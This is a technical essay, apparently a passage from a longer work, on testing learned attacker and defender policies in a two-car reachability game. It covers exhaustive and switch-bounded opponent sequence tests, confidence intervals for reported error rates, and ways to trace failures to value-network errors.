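to the rate at which the value changes, and appears in no other term. A defender that wants V to rise as fast as possible should turn fully one way if ∂V/∂θ is positive and fully the other way if it is negative. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) finds the best actions for a Dubins car this way, by collecting the terms that each input multiplies. If ∂V/∂θ is zero, this argument gives no preference, and driving straight may be the right choice for a while. That is a good reason to keep it on the list.

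Control engineers call such all-or-nothing behaviour bang-bang. With several bounded inputs, the best combination sets each input to its minimum or maximum. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) uses this to train neural networks that choose between the two for each input.

The result covers which actions the opponent needs, but it still allows the opponent to switch between them at any moment. The winning sequence +, +, +, −, − uses only extreme actions, but a hold interval of five removes it. Adding intermediate actions to the list would not have helped. Even when the opponent can choose at every time step, extreme actions may not be enough, because each one lasts a whole step. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of crossing a knife-edge ridge, where any full turn leads over the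 side. The paper proves a bound on the resulting loss for a single player, using the distance from the best action to the nearest extreme and the sensitivity of the dynamics to the action. It adds that the loss is usually much smaller in practice, because rapid switching between extremes can often approximate an intermediate action. A long hold interval rules out rapid switching.

A separate result comes from min-max predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans some steps ahead so as to minimise its cost under the worst disturbance. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control using a single linear program*, describe it as well established that only extreme disturbances need checking if the model is linear, the cost is convex and the allowed disturbances form a polytope (a shape with flat faces and corners). Any allowed disturbance sequence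 W is then a weighted average of sequences W₁, W₂, … that stay at the corners. Convexity means that the cost J of an average is at most the average of the costs:

$$J\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i W_i\Big) \ \le\ \sum_i \lambda_i\, J(W_i) \ \le\ \max_i J(W_i)$$

So some corner sequence is at least as bad as W. *Reducing the computational effort of min-max model predictive control* (König and Mönnigmann, 2020) gives an example in which one disturbance varies between −1 and 1. A 10-step horizon then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corner sequences.

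The two-car game doesn't meet these conditions. If the attacker comes straight down the middle, a defender that turns either way may miss it, while one that drives straight catches it. The defender then does the most damage with its middle action, driving straight, whereas a convex cost is always greatest at an end of the action range.

Even a linear model can have its worst case between the extremes of an uncertain quantity if that quantity multiplies the state. *Automatic scenario generation for efficient solution of robust optimal control problems* (Zagorowska, Falugi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the next state is (*d* − 0.5) times the current state plus a control input. The state starts at 0, the inputs are −1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, and *d* is an unknown constant between −0.5 and 0.5. The state should stay at or below zero. It ends at −1 for the lowest *d*, 1 for the highest,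 and about 1.17 for *d* near 0.2, so testing only the two extremes would miss the worst case.

The worst case is in the middle here because *d* stays constant. If *d* could change at every step, the final state would vary linearly with each step's *d* when the others are fixed, so some combination of extremes would be worst. Setting *d* to 0.5 at the fourth input and −0.5 at the fifth takes the state to 2. A hold interval creates the same problem because it applies one action over several steps, so testing only the extremes becomes less reliable as the interval gets longer.

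Engineers often use extreme values for nonlinear systems anyway. Karg and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, note that extreme values represent the set of reachable states exactly in the linear case but only approximately in their nonlinear case. *On the Practical Design of Tube-Enhanced Multi-Stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2022) recommends the extremes plus the nominal value as a rule of thumb, and cites earlier industrial case studies in which controllers designed that way met their constraints for all the disturbances considered. Left, straight and right are likewise two extremes and a nominal value. This is a sensible choice for a car, but no theorem justifies it for a coarse hold interval and a neural policy.

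### Between two listed sequences

To argue that an unlisted sequence must turn out much like the closest listed ones, a tester needs a bound on how fast the outcome can change from one sequence to another. Zagorowska and colleagues prove a bound for scenarios not on their list, assuming continuously differentiable dynamics and constraints. Their bound is loose because it includes a term for the overall size of the trajectories, which doesn't shrink however close two scenarios are. A bound that shrinks as sequences get closer requires nearby sequences to lead to nearby trajectories.

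A policy that picks the best-scoring action can respond very differently to two nearly identical opponent action sequences. Suppose the defender is dead ahead and the attacker's network scores a left turn at −0.0310 and a right turn at −0.0305, where lower is better, so the attacker turns left. If the defender had started its last turn one step later, the slightly different state might change the left turn's score to −0.0300, and the attacker would turn right. A change of 0.001 in one score would then switch the action from one extreme to the other. If the attacker keeps turning for half a unit of time in each case, its two final positions are 0.46 apart, almost twice the capture range.

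A jump like this can occur even with a perfect attacker, because the attacker must pass the defender on one side or the other, and both sides are equally good at the point where its choice switches. A learned attacker may give the two sides close scores only because one of the scores is wrong. The listed sequences could then all lead to the good side while a similar unlisted sequence leads to the bad one.

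Li and colleagues prove that the value of their version of the game changes gradually with the state if the discount is strong enough to offset the rate at which the dynamics separate neighbouring states. Their proof is for the value under best play from both sides, so it doesn't limit how abruptly the results of one frozen policy can change with the state.

### Bounding the number of switches instead

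Other fields restrict their tests in similar ways. Falsification is the search for an input that makes a simulated cyber-physical system, such as an aircraft with its flight computer, violate a requirement. The inputs are often held constant over fixed intervals. In *Counter Optimization-Based Testing of Flight Envelope Protections*, Braun, Steffensen and colleagues (2022) tested a controller meant to keep an aircraft's load factor (the ratio of lift to weight) within a limit of 7.0. Every half second for eight seconds, their opponent chose one of three stick positions and one of three wind commands. Nine joint actions at each of 16 decisions give 1.9 × 10¹⁵ sequences, too many to simulate, so they trained a double deep Q-network to search for one that would exceed the limit.

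The engineers' guess at the worst case produced a load factor of 9.3. The learner reached 9.6 by adding a gust from above during the pull-up and then reversing it. Braun and colleagues note that this may not be the true worst case. A complete search would find any listed sequence that produces a higher load factor, but it would still exclude gusts that start between two half-second marks. Their restriction on the wind has some physical basis, since the simulator turns each command into a smooth gust of at most 10 metres per second.

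In bounded-exhaustive testing, software testers limit the size of the input instead, running a program on every input up to a chosen size. For a sorting routine, this could mean all 3,906 lists of up to five numbers from 1 to 5, including the empty list. Testers assume that most bugs show up on some small input, but these tests would miss, for example, a bug in code that the routine uses only for lists longer than 16. Raising the size limit only adds tests, so a larger search still finds every bug that a smaller one found.

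An opponent list can work like this if "small" means few changes of action. The defender may switch at any of the 50 steps, but only a limited number of times. *Min-max piecewise constant optimal control for multi-model linear systems* (2014) separates the two choices in a similar way when designing a controller, looking first for the best switching times and then for the best input values. For the two-car game, the numbers are manageable:

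| Most switches allowed | Sequences | Steps if sharing beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 297 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 14,409 | 242,700 |
| 3 | 456,585 | 5,769,900 |
| 4 | 10,626,633 | 107,470,380 |

At a million steps per second, testing every sequence with at most three switches takes about six seconds per start state, and allowing four switches takes just under two minutes. In the example on the line, a limit of one switch gives 27 five-step sequences, including the winning one.

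Neither list replaces the other. Only 2,505 of the 59,049 held sequences have three switches or fewer, and a defender that weaves constantly will appear only among the rest. Running both lists takes little computation. The held list can also help the tester choose the switch limit. If most of the captures found with it involve two or three switches, a search over free switching times is likely to find more. If they involve seven or eight, the tester needs a shorter hold interval.

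## What the test found in the two-car game

Hsu and colleagues ran the sequence test in the last experiment of their 2021 paper, which measured two kinds of error. They compared the network's predicted values with rollouts to see how well the network had learned from its data. They also compared rollouts with the worst listed defender sequence to see how close the learned play was to optimal.

| Forecast | Test | Start states | Success forecast, test fails | Failure forecast, test succeeds |
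|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | Rollout against the learned defender | 11,390,625 | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| Rollout value | Worst listed sequence | 500 per group, or 500 in total | 33% | 1.2% |

### Predicted values against rollouts

The 15⁶ (about 11.4 million) start states combine 225 attacker positions in the ring between the two circles, 225 defender positions anywhere inside the outer circle, and 15 headings for each car. The two learned policies played each other for 100 time steps from each start state.

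It isn't clear what the 23.3% is a percentage of. The paper takes its rates from a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of forecast and outcome. By the usual convention, a false-success rate is a share of the rollouts that failed, which would mean the network forecast success for 23.3% of the starts from which the attacker went on to lose. Someone relying on the network would rather know how often a forecast of success is wrong, which depends on how often the attacker loses. On the same reading, 20% of the forecast successes are wrong if the attacker loses half of all rollouts, rising to 37% if it loses 70% of them.

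Some of these errors may also come from rollouts that ended too early. The network predicts whether the attacker will ever reach the target, but the rollout stops after 100 steps. An attacker still circling at that point counts as a failure, even if it would have reached the target later. The paper doesn't report how many rollouts ended this way.

### Rollouts against the list

The sequence test takes far more computation per start state than a rollout. Two rounds can take 885,720 simulation steps, even when the program simulates each beginning shared by several sequences only once. At a million steps per second, testing all 11.4 million states could take 117 days. Hsu and colleagues instead tested a small sample of starts, some where the attacker had won the rollout and some where it had lost.

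In 33% of the cases where the attacker had won, at least one listed sequence stopped it. These cases are false successes of the rollout forecast and real counterexamples within the simulator, because the defender can play any sequence on the list. They may not all be captures, however, because a run that is still unfinished after the second round also has a positive payoff. The paper doesn't separate attackers that the defender caught from those it only delayed.

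The test is harsher than a check on whether the defender's policy is optimal, which is how Hsu and colleagues describe it. An optimal defender does as well as it can against an attacker that plays well, whereas the worst listed sequence is the one that works best against this particular attacker, including its mistakes. In the invented table of nine numbers used earlier to explain Q-learning, the defender's optimal choice was to drive straight. If the attacker wrongly turned right, driving straight would score −0.12 and let the attacker win, while turning left would score 0.05 and stop it. So even a perfect defender could lose some rollouts that a listed sequence would win, and the 33% reflects both weak defending and weak attacking.

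The result also matters for the shield, a safety scheme in the same paper. The shield simulates what would follow a proposed action and allows the action only if the learned policy could still succeed afterward. Otherwise the learned policy takes over. The abstract of the paper's December 2021 version includes the phrase "zero-violation guarantees", which does not appear in the abstract that Hsu and colleagues published in the conference proceedings that July. Such a guarantee is reasonable for a lone car and an accurate simulator. With a defender, the shield also has to predict what the defender will do, and in this sample a third of the successful rollouts turned into failures when the defender did something else.

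### How precise the two rates are

According to the paper, the researchers sampled 500 initial states "from the states with negative and positive" rollout values. That could mean 500 from each group or 500 altogether. The percentages fit both readings, since 1.2% is 6 out of 500 or 3 out of 250, and 33% is 165 out of 500 or about 82 out of 250.

Assume 500 per group. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates for an observed rate *p* in a sample of *n*, and it works better than the simple plus-or-minus formula when errors are rare:

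$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96) and *n* = 500, the formula gives 0.331 ± 0.041 when *p* = 0.33 and 0.016 ± 0.010 when *p* = 0.012.

| Attacker's result in the rollout | Observed error rate | 95% interval, 500 per group | 95% interval, 250 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 33% | 29% to 37% | 27% to 39% |
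| Lost | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% | 0.4% to 3.5% |

The gap between the two groups is far too large to be sampling luck on either reading. But the intervals account only for variation from the choice of start states. Hsu and colleagues averaged the lone-car results over 50 networks trained from different random seeds, whereas they give a single set of rates for the two-car game and don't report how much these vary between training runs. Another network trained the same way could have done noticeably better or worse.

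### Blocking instead of chasing

The paper gives one start state as an example of the 33%. In the rollout, the learned defender immediately chases the attacker, and the attacker reaches the target. In the worst listed run, the defender instead moves to block the attacker's path, and the attacker fails.

Chasing is a poor plan when both cars have the same speed. A defender directly behind an attacker that drives straight never gets closer. A defender that starts to the side gets closer, but not close enough. Suppose the attacker has 0.47 left to drive to the target, and the defender is 0.52 away at a right angle to the attacker's path. Even if the defender can turn instantly, always steering at the attacker only shrinks the gap towards half its starting size, 0.26, which is just outside the capture range of 0.25. If it instead drives towards the point where the attacker will enter the target,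 it is √(0.52² + 0.47²) − 0.47 = 0.23 from that point when the attacker arrives, which is close enough for a capture.

The learned defender's preference for chasing may also have affected the attacker's training, since the attacker learned by playing against it. Hsu similarly writes in *General Examination Abstract*, a summary of doctoral work, that a sub-optimal defender leaves the attacker unable to deal with the worst opponents.

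Hsu and colleagues think the attacker in the illustrated run could possibly have reached the target before the defender got in the way. The defender makes some odd-looking moves, including a clockwise turn in the bottom left of the arena, that lead to a rarely visited state. Hsu and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure to an inaccurate value estimate in that state. If they are right, the attacker could have won from this start. Hsu says a defender can use such weak spots to "fool" the attacker with behaviour that is itself sub-optimal. A better attacker would presumably take advantage of the same moves.

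### When the worst listed run is milder than the rollout

The 1.2% comes from starts where the learned defender won the rollout but no listed sequence stopped the attacker. This can happen because the learned defender doesn't have to follow the hold interval.

A 50-step sequence has 49 points where the action can change, and the list allows changes at only nine of them. A defender that changes action once, at a random point, has an 18% chance of producing a listed sequence. With two changes the chance is about 3%, and with three it is about 0.5%. So when the learned defender changes action several times in a rollout, its own sequence will usually not be on the list.

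Adding the learned defender's recorded actions to the list removes the anomaly. Write *L* for the original list and *d* for the recorded sequence. Then

$$\text{worst}\big(L \cup \{d\}\big) = \text{the worse of}\ \big\{\text{worst}(L),\ \text{rollout}\big\}$$

because replaying *d* reproduces the rollout. If the attacker lost the rollout, the enlarged list now contains a run in which it fails, so the 1.2% drops to zero. If the attacker won the rollout, the extra run is a success and can't displace a capture or an unfinished run, so the 33% stays the same. The addition needs no new simulation if the tester saved the rollout.

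The tester should add the full 100-step run after both rounds are over. Adding only its first 50 steps to the first round may not work, because the attacker might still be free at step 50 and be captured at step 70. If another unfinished run ranks as worse, the second round continues that one instead, and the results again omit the known capture.

The 1.2% is not a reliable estimate of how often the list misses winning sequences in general, because many starts in the lost group are easy for the list. An attacker more than about 0.71 from the centre and facing straight outward can't turn tightly enough to stay inside the outer circle, so it loses whatever the defender does. If the sampled positions are spread evenly by area, about 14% of all starts are hopeless for this reason or because of a similar outward heading. In about 5%, the defender begins within capture range. Even a coarse list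 can't get either kind of start wrong. The lost group gives little information about the more important starts, the 67% of rollout wins that survived the list, where an unlisted sequence might still beat the attacker.

Hsu and colleagues also report that the attacker "barely escapes" in the cases where it lost the rollout but beat every sequence on the list, with an average exhaustive value of −0.02. If each group has 500 starts, this average covers only six of them. In the simplest case, a payoff of −0.02 means that the defender came within 0.27 of the attacker, 0.02 short of a capture. A slightly different turn could easily have changed the result, which fits the explanation that the list was too coarse.

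However, this number depends on when the simulator stops. If it stops as soon as the attacker enters the target, the attacker has had at most one step to get inside, so even a comfortable win can have a payoff close to zero. The −0.02 is evidence of a narrow escape only if the runs continue after the attacker enters, or if comfortable wins under the same stopping rule score much lower. The paper gives no average payoff for ordinary wins to compare it with.

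### The published code and later studies

The public record contains no second set of error rates for this experiment. The proceedings abstract has none, and neither does the README that Hsu and colleagues published with their code. The README gives a command for training the two-car network but no separate command for the sequence test.

The README's command differs from the paper on one training setting, the discount factor γ. The paper raises γ gradually during training. The command sets it to 0.9999 and omits the option that another README command uses to raise it gradually. The effect on an exact solution would be small, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.99. The effect on training could be larger, because a γ that starts near 1 slows learning and, according to the paper, stops the network from learning the values well. Unless the script raises γ by default, someone who runs the published command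 may get a network with different weaknesses from the one in the paper.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the test. Li and colleagues, who extended the theory to games a year later, describe the 2021 work as treating the problem without an adversary, which is true of its theorems but not of its two-car experiment. Researchers in two later projects look for strong opponents in other ways. Fisac and co-authors (2022) train a controller alongside an adversary in simulation, much as Hsu had proposed doing next. In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) match policies from different training methods against each other. The attacker in such a match faces only trained defenders, so it meets a sequence like the odd clockwise turn only if one of them happens to play it.

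## Tracing a loss to an error in the value network

Hsu and colleagues blame the attacker's loss in the blocking example on a wrong value estimate in a rarely visited state, but they infer this from a single run. They don't report how often training visited the state, what its correct value is, or whether further training on it would prevent the loss.

The invented table of nine numbers used earlier to explain Q-learning can also show how a wrong estimate might cause a loss. The attacker's worst outcomes were 0.06 for turning left, −0.03 for driving straight and 0.05 for turning right, so it should drive straight. If the network gets one entry wrong and forecasts −0.13 instead of 0.05 when the attacker turns right and the defender turns left, the worst outcome of turning right appears to be −0.08, so the attacker turns right. The learned defender uses the same table and chooses the move with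 the −0.08 entry, which is also a right turn, and the attacker wins. A listed defender that turns left would have stopped the attacker.

A policy that picks the action with the best worst case is sensitive to single errors like this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper on the game-playing program AlphaZero, explains that minimax search carries the largest errors up to the final decision, while averaging over many evaluations tends to cancel them.

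The training settings of the two-car game also make gaps in experience likely. The share of random actions falls from 95% to 5% over the first 30% of training. If the random actions are spread evenly over the nine action pairs, a defender at the 5% level has a 1/60 chance per step of making a particular turn it would otherwise avoid. The chance of five such steps in a row is about 1 in 780 million, whereas a listed defender routinely makes turns like that. Early training was more random, but the memory holds only 50,000 steps, so those games had probably dropped out of it long before the four million updates ended. Games that started in unusual positions may have filled some of the gaps.

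### Four explanations for a loss

An error in the value network is only one possible reason the attacker loses to a listed sequence. The starting state may already be lost against perfect play, in which case the attacker won the rollout only because the learned defender was weak. The run may also have stopped too early, or the simulator may be wrong.

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, count a state as a bug only if some other policy does better from it. If the failure was unavoidable, the policy is not to blame. The sequence test can't make this distinction because it varies only the defender's actions. Consider two small games in which the attacker moves once and the defender replies once:

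| Attacker's move | Defender's reply | Result in game A | Result in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Chase | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| Left | Block | Attacker loses | Attacker loses |
| Right | Chase | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| Right | Block | Attacker wins | Attacker loses |

The frozen attacker goes left and the learned defender chases, so the attacker wins the rollout in both games. The test then tries both replies, and blocking wins for the defender. In game A, going left is a mistake, since going right wins whatever the defender does. In game B, the attacker is lost from the start. The two games differ only in the last row, which the test never simulates because the frozen attacker never goes right.

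Players sometimes win from positions that are lost against perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and let it play both sides. A perfect solver classed 814 of the positions in those games as lost for the player about to move, yet that player won from 117 of them, or 14%. Some of the attacker's successful rollouts in the two-car game may also be wins from lost positions.

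Settling the question requires searching over the attacker's choices too. According to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning. A coarse version of the search is feasible for the two cars. If both must hold each action for five steps, the tree has nine branches per interval and takes 19.6 billion steps, or about five and a half hours per start state at a million steps per second. If the attacker can win this restricted game, the frozen policy made a mistake, at least against the listed defenders. If it can't, the question stays open, because the real attacker can change its action at every step.

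A check that takes much less computation compares a policy's results from two related states. If the policy does worse from the easier state than from the harder one, it must have made a mistake in the easier one. *Gimitest* (2026) applies this to a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, using a smaller tilt as the easier state, and finds over 100 bugs. A smaller tilt isn't always easier, though, because the pole may already be swinging.

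The symmetry of the two-car game avoids that problem. Both circles have the same centre, so rotating the two cars about it doesn't change who should win or which sequences are on the defender's list. If the attacker beats every listed sequence from one orientation but loses from another, the loss comes from an error in the policy, because the attacker could have avoided it by playing as it does from the first orientation, rotated to match. Each extra orientation takes less than a second to test. Mirror images work too, because swapping left and right turns also leaves the list unchanged.

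A run may end before the attacker reaches the target even if the value network has no error. In an exact solution, only the discount favors arriving sooner, and γ is 0.999999 by the end of training. If the target margin is 0.30 and the state's value is −0.20, a step of delay changes the value by only 0.0000005. A neural network is unlikely to be that accurate, so the attacker may wander among winning states without ever reaching the target. Running the simulation for longer distinguishes a slow attacker from one that never arrives.

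The simulator is harder to check. In a purely simulated game it defines what is true, but a coarse time step can still produce a capture that a finer one would not. Before trying both cars' recorded actions on real cars, a tester can replay them in the simulator with a time step half as long and see whether the capture still happens. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a similar check for a system whose simulator and reward function are both neural networks. The learned simulator starts from the state where the agent failed, and a person steers by keyboard to see whether the simulated motion or the predicted reward goes wrong.

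### Working back from the capture

The network's predictions along a losing run can help to locate the mistake. With exact values, a forecast of success can never turn into a forecast of failure while the attacker follows the table. Outside the target *l* is positive, so a negative value has to come from the next states, and the attacker picks the action whose worst next state is best. Therefore

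$$V(s) < 0 \ \text{ and } \ l(s) > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(s') \le V(s) \ \text{ for every defender action}$$

A captured attacker has a positive value. So if the network predicted success at the start and the run ended in a capture, at least one predicted value along the way was wrong. The capture does not prove that the attacker could have won, because the starting state may already have been lost, in which case the first prediction was wrong.

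The network sometimes predicted failure from starts where the attacker then won the rollout, and a loss from one of these starts can occur without a value error. In the two-car game, the rate of such predictions was 6.7%. If that is a share of the successful rollouts, these starts can account for at most 6.7 of the 33 percentage points of rollout wins that turned into losses. The other 26 or so points must involve a value error wherever the loss was a capture rather than an unfinished run.

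Here is an invented run in which the defender catches the attacker at step 30, just 0.08 from the target:

| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Payoff of the rest of the run | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Read from right to left, both rows show the attacker failing until they diverge at step 20, where the network still forecasts success. But the attacker may have made its mistake earlier, for example at step 10, with the network's forecast staying wrong for another 15 steps.

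In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between cause and symptom for AI agents that fix software. They restart an agent from intermediate points of a failed run, many times each, to find where its chance of success drops. They also asked four AI models to read 47 failed runs and name the first mistake in each. Only 7 of the 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop, and about two thirds of the labelled steps they measured directly showed no drop. Blaming the odd clockwise turn in the blocking example is also a judgment made by looking at a run, and restarting is a way to test it, although coding agents are very different from cars.

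A frozen deterministic attacker does the same thing after every restart, so the tester has to change one of its actions. The whole diagnosis could go like this:

1. Record the predicted value and the payoff of the rest of the run at each step, and find the last step where their signs differ.
2. Go back through the decision points from there. At each one, make the attacker hold each of its other actions for five steps, then return control to the frozen policy and simulate every remaining defender sequence.
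3. Stop at the first point you reach where an alternative beats all of those sequences. The attacker's original choice there was a mistake.
4. Count the training states close to that point, and compare the count with similar points on runs that the attacker won.
5. Train the network further on games that start near that point, then repeat the sequence test.

Step 2 needs to simulate every remaining sequence, not just the one that won before. If the attacker turns the other way, the old sequence may send the defender to an empty part of the arena, while a defender that could choose again would follow the attacker. Trying two alternatives at each of the ten decision points, all the way back to the start, takes only 1.3 million simulation steps. If no single change saves the attacker, it may have needed two or more changes, or the starting position may already have been lost. The next thing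 to try is then the larger search over both cars' actions.

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) uses a similar substitution, but to rank a policy's decisions by importance. It replaces the policy's choice in selected states with a default, such as repeating the previous action, and ranks decisions lower where the default does well.

Counting training states requires a log of the whole training run, since the memory keeps only a small part. The tester also has to choose what counts as close in six dimensions, so the comparison with winning runs matters more than the count itself. If the attacker's mistakes happen in states that are no rarer than the others, rarity doesn't explain them.

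The retraining step also needs a control, because any further training changes the network and might fix one loss by accident while creating another. A second copy should get the same number of extra updates on ordinary games, and both copies should be tested against every sequence on the list, from new start states as well as the old one. If only the copy trained near the mistake improves, Hsu and colleagues' explanation is much better supported.

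### Networks checked against known answers

For a single Dubins car, geometry gives the exact set of starting states from which the car can safely reach the target. Hsu and colleagues trained networks for two versions of this task. The car's speed was 0.5 in both versions, and its minimum turning radius was 0.60 in one and 0.75 in the other.

| Error | Radius 0.60 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Network forecasts success, rollout fails | 6.6% | 7.9% |
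| Network forecasts failure, rollout succeeds | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Rollout fails, although the car could have succeeded | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The first two rows compare the network with its own policy's rollouts and don't use the exact solution, though Hsu and colleagues report that the learned values also match the exact ones poorly. The paper gives the last row as the false-failure rate of the rollout forecast but doesn't state what the forecast was compared with. It must be the exact solution, because comparing the rollouts with themselves would show no errors. Those failures are due to the policy, since there is no opponent. The paper doesn't give the overlap between the rows, so we can't tell how many of the network's false successes began in states where the car could have succeeded.

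Solved board games are a better test of whether rarity causes errors. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangle. Kong and colleagues used extra hints from a solver to train one version of AlphaZero to play it. On a 10-by-11 board, this version made no mistakes in 60 full games, but it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Kong and colleagues suggest that the agent is brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. The same explanation would fit an attacker that has mostly faced one style of defence.

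Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, tested the link to training visits directly by comparing AlphaZero's predictions with the true value of every legal tic-tac-toe position. The program played optimally, but its value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. About 4% of positions had very large errors, such as confidently predicting a loss in a won position. Those errors essentially disappeared when training games started from random positions. The two-car study lacks this kind of retraining evidence, although tic-tac-toe is small enough for training to visit every position many times.

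In larger games, Grupen and colleagues looked for errors by forcing AlphaZero to play the move it considered least promising. They found 10,241 badly valued endgame positions in 100,000 games of 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in 100,000 games of Connect Four. A changed training method reduced the average error in these positions by 55% and 45% respectively. Steinmetz and colleagues likewise improved their search for bugs by steering random walks towards unfamiliar states and states where the policy did badly.

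AlphaZero-type programs normally look several moves ahead, which can hide errors in the network. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) compared the chess program Leela Chess Zero with endgame tablebases, which list the correct result of every position with a few pieces left. In endings with a queen against a rook, the stronger of two networks threw away a win or draw in 4,011 of about 1.6 million positions when it played without search. With 400 search simulations per move, the number fell to 46. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports a similar effect in competitive Pokémon battles. In 33 late positions with known value ranges, the worst-calibrated network's direct estimate was outside the range 79% of the time, but a short search using the same network always gave a value within it. The two-car attacker has no such search to correct its table.

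Searching longer doesn't always lead to a better move. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) played the Go program KataGo against an exact solver from endgame positions that KataGo should have won. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of the games. In one puzzle, it found a winning move with a short search but switched to a losing one with a longer search. Its estimates were high for both winning and losing moves, so they were little help in choosing between them.

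### Wrong values that leave the action unchanged

The attacker only needs to rank its three actions correctly, so it can choose well even when their values are wrong. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) point out that adding the same error to every value of a perfect network would make it look inaccurate without changing its choices.

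Errors that differ between entries can be harmless too if they are small enough. In the table of nine numbers, driving straight has a worst outcome of −0.03 and the next best action has 0.05, a gap of 0.08. If every entry is wrong by less than ε, each worst outcome also moves by less than ε, so the attacker still drives straight whenever

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{0.05 - (-0.03)}{2} = 0.04$$

Larger errors may or may not matter, depending on where they fall. Three chess positions from Haque and colleagues show how little the size of an error can tell you. The correct values are 1 for a win and 0 for a draw:

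| Winning move | Network's value | Drawing move | Network's value | Higher-valued move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to g1 | 0.35 | Queen to a1 | 0.01 | Wins |
| King to d3 | 0.85 | King to c3 | 0.91 | Draws |
| King to b5 | 0.271 | King to d6 | 0.283 | Draws |

In the first position the network underestimates the winning move by 0.65 and still ranks it higher. In the second it underestimates the winning move by only 0.15, but it overrates the drawing move by even more. (Leela Chess Zero also uses a separate estimate of how promising each move is, so it doesn't simply play the higher-valued one.)

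Vehicle controllers have the same problem in a continuous form. In *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2023) found that a controller with low value errors isn't necessarily safe. The best action depends on the slope of the value function, and a network whose values are close to correct everywhere can still have a slope with the wrong sign. This could make a car steer left instead of right and cause a collision.

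Boige and colleagues measured value accuracy and quality of play separately. They trained a network on Connect Four with one-step updates and no tree search, much like the two-car network. It learned more accurate values than AlphaZero but played slightly worse. Against AlphaZero using 512 search simulations per move, it averaged −0.09, where −1 means losing every game and 1 means winning every game. The same method averaged 0.38 in Hex on a 7-by-7 board.

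The sequence test depends only on what the attacker does, so it misses any value error that leaves the attacker's choices unchanged. Comparing predicted values with rollouts can catch some of these errors. These errors matter when someone uses the predicted value itself, for example to decide from which states the controller can safely take over.

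## Computing the exact worst opponent

Different opponent sequences can lead to the same state. From that state on, a frozen deterministic policy acts the same way whichever sequence led there, so the opponent's best continuation is also the same. Dynamic programming can therefore find the worst opponent without listing sequences, by calculating the best continuation once for each state and storing it in a table.

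Freezing the audited policy π leaves the opponent as the only player with choices to make. Write W_t(s) for the highest payoff the opponent can force from state s at step t, and f for the simulator. At the last step T, W_T(s) is max{*l*(s), *g*(s)}. For earlier steps,

$$W_t(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \max_{d} W_{t+1}\big(f(s, \pi(s), d)\big) \big\} \Big\}$$

This is the undiscounted update from training without the minimum over the attacker's actions, because the attacker's action is now fixed at π(s).

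### Merging paths that meet

In the earlier example, an opponent starts at 0 on a line and moves by −1, 0 or +1 at each step. It wins only if it is at +3 after three steps and at +1 after five. The calculation works backwards from step five, where the only winning position is +1. At step four the winning positions are 0, +1 and +2, because each is within one move of +1. At step three the opponent has to be at +3, which is a winning position because it can move from there to +2. Starting from 0, it can reach +3 in three steps only by moving through +1 and +2, and both moves are allowed, so it can win.

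The calculation checks three moves from each of 25 combinations of position and time, or 75 moves. The tree of sequences with shared beginnings has 363. The difference grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Steps | Sequences | Moves if sharing beginnings | Moves if merging positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 363 | 75 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,572 | 300 |
| 50 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 7,500 |

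This computation has only 7,500 moves to check, so it does not require a hold interval. The table also covers every start state at once, unlike the sequence test.

Merging is only valid if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. If the policy has memory, that memory is part of the state, and the number of states may grow so much that merging no longer helps. Randomness is easier to handle, because the tester can record the opponent's chance of winning from each state and average over the random outcomes. This method gives the correct result for an opponent that reacts. A list of fixed sequences can understate that result, as it did in the example with the two gates.

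### Why continuous states are harder

The positions and headings of the two cars are real numbers, so two runs may never reach exactly the same joint state. The defender's own paths sometimes meet. For example, if it drives straight for one interval, then turns left for one and right for one, it ends up in the same place as if it had made the two turns first and then driven straight. But the attacker reacts along the way and may end up in a different place in each case.

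The usual remedy is a grid. With 50 cells along each of the six dimensions, simulating three defender actions from the middle of every cell takes 47 billion steps, or about 13 hours at a million steps per second. The result is approximate because the attacker may turn left in one part of a cell and right in another. Rotational symmetry can't shrink the grid, since the frozen network may act differently when the whole game is rotated.

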